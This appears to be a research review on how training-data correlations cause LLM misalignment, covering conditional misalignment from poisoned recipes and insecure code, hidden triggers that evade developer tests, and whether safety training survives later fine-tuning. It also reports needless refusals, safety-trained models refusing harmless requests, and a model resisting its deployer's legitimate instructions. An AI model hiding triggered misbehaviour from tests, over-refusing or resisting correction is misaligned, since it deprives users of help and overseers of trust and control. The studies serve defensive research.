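These are failure rates on the worst prompts a search could find, not in ordinary use. With the settings that Murray and colleagues describe as typical, a search tries 360 prompts in each of 5 to 15 rounds and runs 15 times in parallel. The 75 prompts are therefore the worst of between 27,000 and 81,000. A figure of 100% means that the search could fill its list with needless refusals, but it is little evidence of how often users meet one. Most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of replies even when the researchers reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled each version 100 times. The failures were much rarer when the researchers added the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its own Claude products.

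### Tracing a habit to its dataset

To test whether training data caused such habits, Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, a model whose developers at the research institute Ai2 have published all of its training data. For a given failure, their tracing tool finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that most resemble the misplaced behaviour. It then counts which features the prompts for those responses have in common.

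Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. The tool linked 831 of the 1,000 matches to elaborate vocabulary. For example, "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Small datasets also affected the model's behaviour. Only 220 of about 940,000 training prompts taught the model that Ai2 had made it, yet it went on to say that Ai2 had also made other companies' models.

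A correlation like this can also lower test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In 65% of that dataset's responses, the assistant called algebra software that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content, the model made fake calls to this software 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

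These are correlations, so the researchers also retrained the model on altered data. One dataset of about 11,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 to push back against users, and about 250 of the prompts asked about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing the false-invention examples reduced this error, as did adding examples about true inventions. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also made the model less likely to contradict users about true inventions, so the error came partly from the combination of datasets.

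Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the correlations that the researchers measured, so increasing model size did not prevent the problem. Reinforcement learning strengthened some of these correlations and weakened others. Most of the resulting failures were annoying but not dangerous. The same mechanism is more serious when one of the datasets teaches something harmful.

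### Poisoned recipes and insecure code

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by mixing bad data with good. They first wrote recipes in which fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves, and all other dishes were safe. Poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each training set. After training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these sets, they asked both models eight open-ended questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

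With 20% poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to behave badly more generally when fish or the sea came up, not just to poison fish dishes. This is called conditional misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad part of the training data.

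The separation was incomplete in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when the share of poisonous recipes was 10%, and more at 30%. Dubiński and colleagues report these results in their appendix, although they write in their main text that ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers at any share.

In the second experiment, the bad and good data had little in common. The bad data was code with hidden security flaws, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, and the good data was helpful chat. The researchers asked the model the same eight questions with and without a system prompt telling it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The requested format is harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when given this prompt.

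| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding-style prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every share of insecure code up to 90%. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would probably have approved a GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code.

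With the coding-style prompt, models gave more bad answers on average as the share of insecure code rose. But on some questions, including one that offers to grant the model a single wish, bad answers were most frequent at an intermediate share and became rarer with more insecure code. The researchers trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap, so this pattern was not noise. They do not explain it. A developer therefore can't test one mixture on one question and assume that a mixture with less bad data will do better on it.

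### What happened when the good data came later

Developers might also train a model on good data after it has become misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, all of them on two of the eight questions.

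This is about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the researchers present it as a hidden failure. But it is far lower than the 22.3% seen after mixed training with 20% insecure code. The two procedures used different amounts of each kind of data, so the order of training may not explain the difference. Still, in this experiment the later training also removed most of the triggered behaviour.

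The result was worse in a larger case, which Dubiński and colleagues cite from 2025 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The models had learned to cheat at programming tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The gap was between chat and tool use, as with Claude 4.

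### Damage contained, or damage out of sight

Conditional misalignment leaves a model's behaviour good in most situations, which benefits users who never encounter the trigger. But developers judge a model by testing it, and if their tests don't include the trigger, they see only the good behaviour.

The size of the error depends on how the tests differ from real use. Let $m_c$ be the rate of bad behaviour in context $c$, $d_c$ the share of real use that happens in that context, and $t_c$ its share of the test prompts. The tests then underestimate the overall rate by

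$$\sum_c (d_c-t_c)\,m_c.$$

Suppose a tenth of the prompts a model receives are coding-style and get bad answers 22.3% of the time, while the rest get them 0.4% of the time. The overall rate is 2.6%, but a test without coding-style prompts gives 0.4%. Users would soon notice a trigger of this kind because coding is among the most common uses of language models, but a trigger on a rarer subject might stay hidden for a long time.

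Mixing in benign data can also make misalignment harder to notice without eliminating it. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone misbehaves on ordinary questions often enough for a developer to notice. Making benign chat a tenth of the training mixture reduced that rate to below 0.4%, but a quarter of the answers to coding-style prompts were still misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues argue that mixing may still be worthwhile if developers know its limits, because it often eliminates the bad behaviour that needs no trigger and also lowers the rate when a trigger is present. Their GPT-4o results support the second claim only weakly, since cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the triggered rate by less than three points. In a better test of that claim, Mai and Kaczér (2026, *ContextLift*) trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about computer security, law or medicine and mixed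 in one general safety example for every five bad ones. With a trigger present, this lowered misaligned answers from 63.4% to 18.9% for security, from 69.5% to 41.9% for law and, more modestly, from 75.3% to 58.2% for medicine.

Developers who know that triggers exist may still not know which prompts to test. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model will not show it without the instruction. They used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. Many did so when given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", and also when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Few testers would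 have thought to try that second instruction, because it is the opposite of the one used in training. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction caused much less trouble.

### Variety that cuts across datasets

In the recipes, fish always appeared with poison. In the second experiment, code always had security flaws and chat always had good answers. Adding a third dataset, about gardening for example, would raise every measure of diversity but leave these links intact. Adding examples of good behaviour in the contexts that so far appear only with bad behaviour might break the links.

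Varied wording within a dataset does not stop misaligned behaviour from becoming tied to a framing that all the examples share. In one dataset that Dubiński and colleagues tested, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, phrasing their requests and reasons in many different ways. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had an educational framing. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%).

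Mai and Kaczér tried to break the link between context and bad answers directly. They divide a prompt into a situation and a request. For example, a user might write that a company has found suspicious activity on its network (the situation) and ask what to do (the request). In their bad-advice data, the subject of the situation always came with a bad answer, and the general safety examples never mentioned that subject. A model could therefore learn to give bad answers whenever security comes up, instead of only when it is asked for security advice.

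Their method takes the opening sentences of prompts in the fine-tuning set, up to the first request, and attaches them to copies of ordinary safety examples. In one copy, a user who feels overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*, and the assistant's good answer is unchanged. The method requires no labels and no knowledge of what the fine-tuning set is about or whether it is harmful. In the security set, it found 358 different opening sentences, all of which had led to bad advice. The 540 copies also paired these sentences with good answers.

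The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions when a sentence about the user's situation brought up the subject of the bad advice. All rows except the first add the same number of examples.

| Added to the bad-advice data | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General safety examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half as many different examples, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
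| The same, with everyday situations added to the second copies | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| The same, with situations from the bad-advice data instead | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last three rows use the same safety examples, so the differences between them must come from the added sentences. Sentences about everyday situations unrelated to the bad advice produced about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the benefit apparently came from showing the model good answers to prompts that open with a situation of any kind, and the rest came from matching the situation to the subject of the bad advice. This is encouraging for developers who don't know which part of their data is bad.

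Another test, by Mai and Kaczér, comes close to comparing the effect of adding more datasets with that of connecting them better. They mixed 600 examples of bad advice into 5,400 ordinary conversations, and the triggered rates for the three subjects were 11.5%, 16.9% and 22.0%. Adding the general safety examples as a third, separate source lowered these to 7.5%, 13.9% and 18.3%. When half of the added examples were copies with borrowed situations, the rates fell to 2.0%, 2.1% and 4.1%. On their version of the poisoned-fish data, including these copies lowered the rate of misaligned answers after a sentence about cooking to 2.9%, compared with 10.0% for general safety data. After a mention of the sea, the rates were nearly equal, at 1.7% and 1.8%.

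The evidence is narrow because it comes from a single small model, and the test sentences covered the same subjects as the borrowed ones. Insecure code had little effect on this model even without a defence, so the method remains untested on the coding-style triggers that worked so well on GPT-4o. Borrowed sentences can stop bad behaviour from spreading to other requests, but when users asked for security, legal or medical advice, over 92% of the answers were still misaligned. A developer who wants good medical advice still has to find and replace the bad examples.

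### Contexts that ought to matter

The borrowed sentences work because the situation should make no difference to the answer, but in other cases the answer should depend on the situation. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was the right advice, such as research data that others need to check a result. The models then gave similar advice about the personal data of mobile app users. Misaligned answers to these privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. The same models stayed below 1% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so this failure also did not show up in general tests.

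Here the models failed to keep two contexts separate. The researchers attribute this to the models' internal representations of the two kinds of question, which were very similar before the extra training, so the training shifted both in much the same way. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, but much of it remained when the researchers reworded the questions.

General safety data did not reliably help, even when it outnumbered the research examples four to one. Fifty good answers to privacy questions returned the rate to its level before training. Murray and colleagues' true inventions worked similarly, by showing the model both sides of a distinction that its data had left out. The same recommendation appears in the third premise of the coverage argument, on examples close to the boundary.

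Fifty examples are easy to produce, so the harder task is finding out where they are needed. Bakman and colleagues chose their pairs of contexts in advance and knew which one would go wrong. A developer with dozens of datasets would have to look for such pairs. An automated search like Murray and colleagues' can help only after someone has described the kind of failure to look for.

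## Whether aligned behaviour survives later training

A developer can search a finished model for failures like these and fix the data that caused them, but someone may then train the model again. In ecological terms, this further training is a lasting disturbance, because its changes to the weights remain after it ends.

### Diverse grassland in a drought

In 2015, ecologists pooled 46 experiments that varied the number of plant species in grassland, and compared growth during unusually wet or dry periods with growth in normal ones. Growth changed by about 50% in communities of one or two species, but by only about 25% in communities of 16 to 32. The result held for moderate and extreme events, and for brief and prolonged ones. A year later, growth had often returned to normal or overshot it in both kinds of community, so diversity had no detectable effect on recovery.

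Some individual experiments have found the opposite. In 2002, Pfisterer and Schmid reported on a drought at the Swiss site of the European grassland experiment that Loreau and Hector had analysed. Van Peer, Nijs and colleagues (2004), in *Species richness and susceptibility to heat and drought extremes*, recount that the more diverse plots lost more plant mass, but not a larger share of what they had. If one plot shrinks from 600 grams to 450 and another from 300 to 225, the first has lost twice as much, but both have lost a quarter. Researchers face the same choice between absolute and proportional loss when they compare two models that start with different alignment scores.

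Van Peer and colleagues' own experiment showed a clearer disadvantage of diversity. They grew eight kinds of grass in containers of 40 plants, either alone or in mixtures of two, four or eight. In August, they stopped watering the containers and heated them under infrared lamps for two weeks. Before the heat, plant mass above ground averaged 260 grams per square metre in single-species containers and 465 in the eight-species mixture, mostly because of complementarity. The mixtures also used more water during the heat wave, and fewer of their plants survived, whatever the species. The containers were 14 centimetres deep, so the grasses all drew on mostly the same water, and the extra growth probably left all of them short.

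*Species richness effects on grassland recovery from drought* reports that more diverse communities recovered faster, but only where the grassland was not very productive.

Only the results on resistance have a clear counterpart in a model, and even these mostly concern droughts that ended. Further training is closer to Pennekamp's experiment, in which the bottles stayed warm throughout and diversity lowered resistance. Ecology therefore gives no general reason to expect varied training data to make aligned behaviour last. Whether it lasts depends on how the later training changes the weights.

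### What holds the weights in place

Suppose that training on the original mixture has settled at a minimum. Moving the weights a distance $y$ in some direction then raises the error by $\tfrac12hy^2$, where $h$ is the curvature in that direction. Now let new data join the mixture with a small weight $\varepsilon$ and a gradient $g$ in the same direction. The combined error changes by

$$\tfrac12hy^2+\varepsilon g\,y,$$

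and this is smallest at

$$y=-\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}.$$

The weights move further if the new data makes up a larger share of the training data or produces a larger gradient, and less far if error on the old data rises steeply as they move. Each old source adds curvature only in directions that affect the model's performance on that source, so it limits movement only in those directions.

Let $\varepsilon=0.1$, and let the new data pull with $g=1$ in each of two directions. General data in the old mixture supplies a curvature of 0.1 in both. The developer can use the whole safety budget on one source that adds a curvature of 2 in the first direction, or divide it between two sources, one adding 1 in the first direction and the other adding 1 in the second.

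| Safety data in the old mixture | Shift in first direction | Shift in second direction |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Two sources | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Dividing the budget makes the larger shift 11 times smaller and nearly doubles the smaller one. That trade-off is worthwhile for a developer who doesn't know which direction later data will push the weights. If it pushes them only in the first direction, the single source protects better. The benefit shrinks as the budget is split among more sources. With twenty directions and a source for each, every source adds a curvature of only 0.1, and the weights move by 0.5 in each direction.

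The calculation is rough because it treats the new data's pull as constant and ignores the slightly smaller shares left for the old sources. More importantly, it assumes that the old sources remain in the mixture, but a customer who fine-tunes a model usually trains on the new data alone. Then the old data's curvature $h$ no longer limits the movement, and each step moves the weights by $\eta g$. After 1,000 steps with $\eta=0.001$, they have moved by 1 in both directions, however varied the old data was, and the error on the original mixture has risen by 1.1 with either safety set. The old data's variety can still help indirectly, for example if it led to weights at which the new data pulls less on aligned behaviour.

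A published theory called elasticity makes a stronger prediction. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, it treats each dataset as pulling on a model with a force that grows with the dataset's size and with the model's distance from it. There is far more pretraining data than alignment data, so a fine-tuned model should slide back towards its pretrained behaviour, even when it is no longer being trained on web pages. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which ten adversarial examples were enough to undo safety training. But harmful examples push a model towards harm directly, so these experiments don't show that models slide back when the new data is neutral.

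### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that models kept most of their safety through later training, which Plaut had expected to erase it. The study tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 144 simulated tasks that require software tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete as many files as it can, and a safe agent has to find out which ones matter.

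Plaut trained the models on pairs of attempts at half of the tasks, first preferring the safer attempt and then the more helpful one, and tested them on the other half. Let $S$ stand for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for one followed by the other. Plaut defines the persistence of safety as

$$\frac{\mathrm{Safety}(S,H)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}{\mathrm{Safety}(S)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}.$$

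In the experiment, 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after later helpfulness training. By the same measure, half of the gain would have persisted if a model scored 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, 2.0 after safety training alone and 1.5 after safety training followed by helpfulness training.

Helpfulness training, however, penalised the models for moving far from the safety-trained versions they started from. This penalty has roughly the same effect as curvature from the old data would, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning without one. Plaut suggests another explanation, that the safety-trained models were already close to a local optimum for helpfulness.

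Across all the ways of combining the two kinds of training, safer models were less helpful ($R^2=0.77$), even when they trained on both at once. The training data contained attempts that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models did not learn to behave this way reliably. Part of what persisted was therefore a reluctance to act. Plaut did not vary the diversity of the safety data, so the study shows that aligned behaviour can last, but not whether diversity helps.

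### After bad medical advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a more adversarial kind of later training by fine-tuning two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. One was their beneficial-trait model, which had improved on most alignment tests after reinforcement learning across 12 domains, and the other was a comparison model. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

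| Test | Fall in the comparison model | Fall in the beneficial-trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice. The comparison model developed emergent misalignment, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects in the beneficial-trait model. On average, its scores fell by 0.26 less than the comparison model's on the three tests unrelated to health, and by 0.07 less on the two health tests.

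The comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from the rewards for good traits or from reinforcement learning of any kind. This weakens the evidence for trait training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the evidence preliminary. They suggest that long reinforcement learning may entrench a model's character, whereas a short fine-tuning run brings one out only shallowly.

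The experiment provides even less evidence about variety. Testing whether variety helps would require putting the health-only model, the twelve-domain model and a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning through the same harmful fine-tuning. The curvature calculation gives no reason to expect the twelve-domain model to stay better aligned, unless some of the trait data stayed in the training mixture.

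### Instructions to behave badly

For hostile prompts, the researchers did use a comparison model with the same amount of reinforcement learning. They instructed the model before each conversation to play a certain character, and averaged its scores over five tests of health and mental-health advice.

| Instruction | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
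| Give misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give forbidden kinds of mental-health reply | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait model started from a higher level, as the diverse Swiss plots did, but it lost less in both absolute and percentage terms. Under the misleading-guidance instruction, its score fell by 0.119, or 26%, while the other model's fell by 0.251, or 64%. The 95% interval for the difference between the two falls is 0.052 to 0.212. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to be careful, so the trait model had not simply become worse at following instructions.

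That distinction matters because aligned behaviour includes accepting human correction, and a model that nobody can change would score perfectly on persistence. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some of a model's decisions can resist a legitimate instruction from the company that deploys it, and that fine-tuning increased this resistance in some conditions.

The hostile instructions were also few and fixed in advance, so the advantage may not hold against an attacker who searches for one that works. All five tests concerned health, one of the domains in the trait data, so they don't show how the model would respond to a hostile prompt on a subject outside its training data.

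### Documents that lasted and documents that faded

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tested whether early training on synthetic documents still affects a model after reinforcement learning, and their results seem to conflict.

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on documents about Claude's constitution. One of them then had the same ordinary fine-tuning, another was trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and the third on good answers to questions about the model's values. The researchers then gave all four models reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and the high-quality examples lasted through this training, and the researchers report that both combined well with it. In related experiments, stories about admirable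 AIs had added to the documents' effect.

OpenAI ran its test in March 2026 on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The first run trained the model on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, the second used documents in which AIs behave badly, and the third used no such documents. All three models then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

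On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were small, and they were smaller still on textbook questions. In open-ended chat, the models trained on documents about good and bad AIs mostly scored alike, and on agentic tasks the three averages did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning may have erased an effect, or the documents may never have had much effect in settings so far from their subject.

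The documents came from an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with such documents making up about 1% of the text. The models answered questions that offered an AI one aligned and one misaligned course of action. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on textbook questions that no document had covered. The models trained with and without these documents then received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the documents made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

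Tice and colleagues then trained their models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The rates hardly changed, and they saw no sign of the return towards pretrained behaviour that the elasticity theory predicts. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. Training on Python probably changes the weights that matter for honesty very little, whereas training on bad advice changes them a lot, so staying aligned after the first is only weak evidence that a model will stay aligned after the second.

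Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests differed in several ways that might explain their results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Many kinds of text about Claude's constitution | Stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a safety dilemma |
| AI described | Mostly Claude itself | Various invented AIs |
| Model | A small Claude model | A model similar to o4-mini |
| Fine-tuning after the documents | General chat and agent tasks, harmless behaviour, or questions about values | Reasoning |
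| Reinforcement learning | Harmless behaviour | Mathematics, code and reasoning |
| Main tests | Honeypots, questions about the constitution, a broad audit | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agent tests |

The reinforcement learning may matter most. Anthropic's training rewarded the same sort of behaviour that the documents described, so it was unlikely to undo their effect. OpenAI's had nothing to do with safety, but scores on all but one of the chat tests rose during it, by enough to outweigh any difference the documents had made. Neither company tried rewarding behaviour that conflicted with the documents. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, the later data did conflict with them, and changing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to cancel most of the documents' influence.

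Variety in format is a less likely explanation, since both sets of documents imitated many kinds of writing. The OpenAI documents were more uniform in content. Tice and colleagues had generated them from 2,671 questions, with thousands of documents for each question. Nearly all of the documents are about an AI choosing between a good action and a bad one. Anthropic's documents described a whole character, and many of the stories among them were about ordinary difficult conversations. This difference might matter, but the two companies' tests differ in too many other ways to tell.

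Both companies tested for blackmail in some form, and their results are closer than they first appear. OpenAI's model did better after reading about well-behaved AIs than after reading about badly behaved ones, and did worst with no documents. On a test of concern for human well-being, however, the documents about badly behaved AIs helped more. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily later. If so, part of the benefit comes from the topic, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behave.

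### Keeping safety examples in the mixture

If old data protects a model only while it remains in training, the obvious remedy is to keep some of it. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which examples to keep. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an older open model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. An automatic grader rated the harm in the model's replies to 700 harmful prompts from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

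The researchers compared random selection with selection balanced across categories of harm. In a third method, behaviour-aware sampling, they also kept only examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The average harm score was 2.37 without safety examples.

| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced across categories | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
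| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that diversity across categories is crucial, but their figures support a weaker claim. The confidence intervals for random and balanced selection overlap at every size, and at 500 examples the scores are the same. A random draw probably covers the common categories well enough. Going from 50 random examples to 250 lowered the score by 1.21, while balancing the categories never lowered it by more than 0.16. Choosing refusals helped about as much as balancing at 150 examples, and more than balancing at 100.

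Adding 150 safety examples increases the training data by less than 1%. So few could plausibly be enough if training on ordinary instructions pushes the model only weakly away from safe behaviour, because a little curvature in the loss would then counter that push. With larger safety sets, however, the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

Harmful data is harder to counter. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to stop the damage from spreading beyond medicine, using only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these in was not enough, because the model learned to do well on the examples without behaving well elsewhere. When the researchers gave the examples enough weight to prevent the damage, the model learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A more diverse safety dataset worked better than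 the general one, but the two also differed in subject.

The most successful of the seven methods compared was a penalty on changes in the model's answers to the alignment examples. For small changes, this penalty grows with the square of the shift in the weights, so it acts like the curvature $h$ in the calculation above. The examples limit changes to the model more when used in this penalty than when used as ordinary training data.

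Even so, this protection is limited. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training conversations, a user proposed the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including answers about capital cities and medicine. Examples in which the assistant corrected a user about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong divisors. Only corrections about divisors did, much as the single source in the curvature example protected only one direction.

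In a simpler test, the researchers taught a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories. Retraining it with swapped colours for words about positive emotions reduced its accuracy on all the other categories to zero. Adding one word from another category to the retraining data improved accuracy on little besides that word. Adding five words from a single other category also improved accuracy on categories they had not added. However, adding five words also meant adding more examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain.
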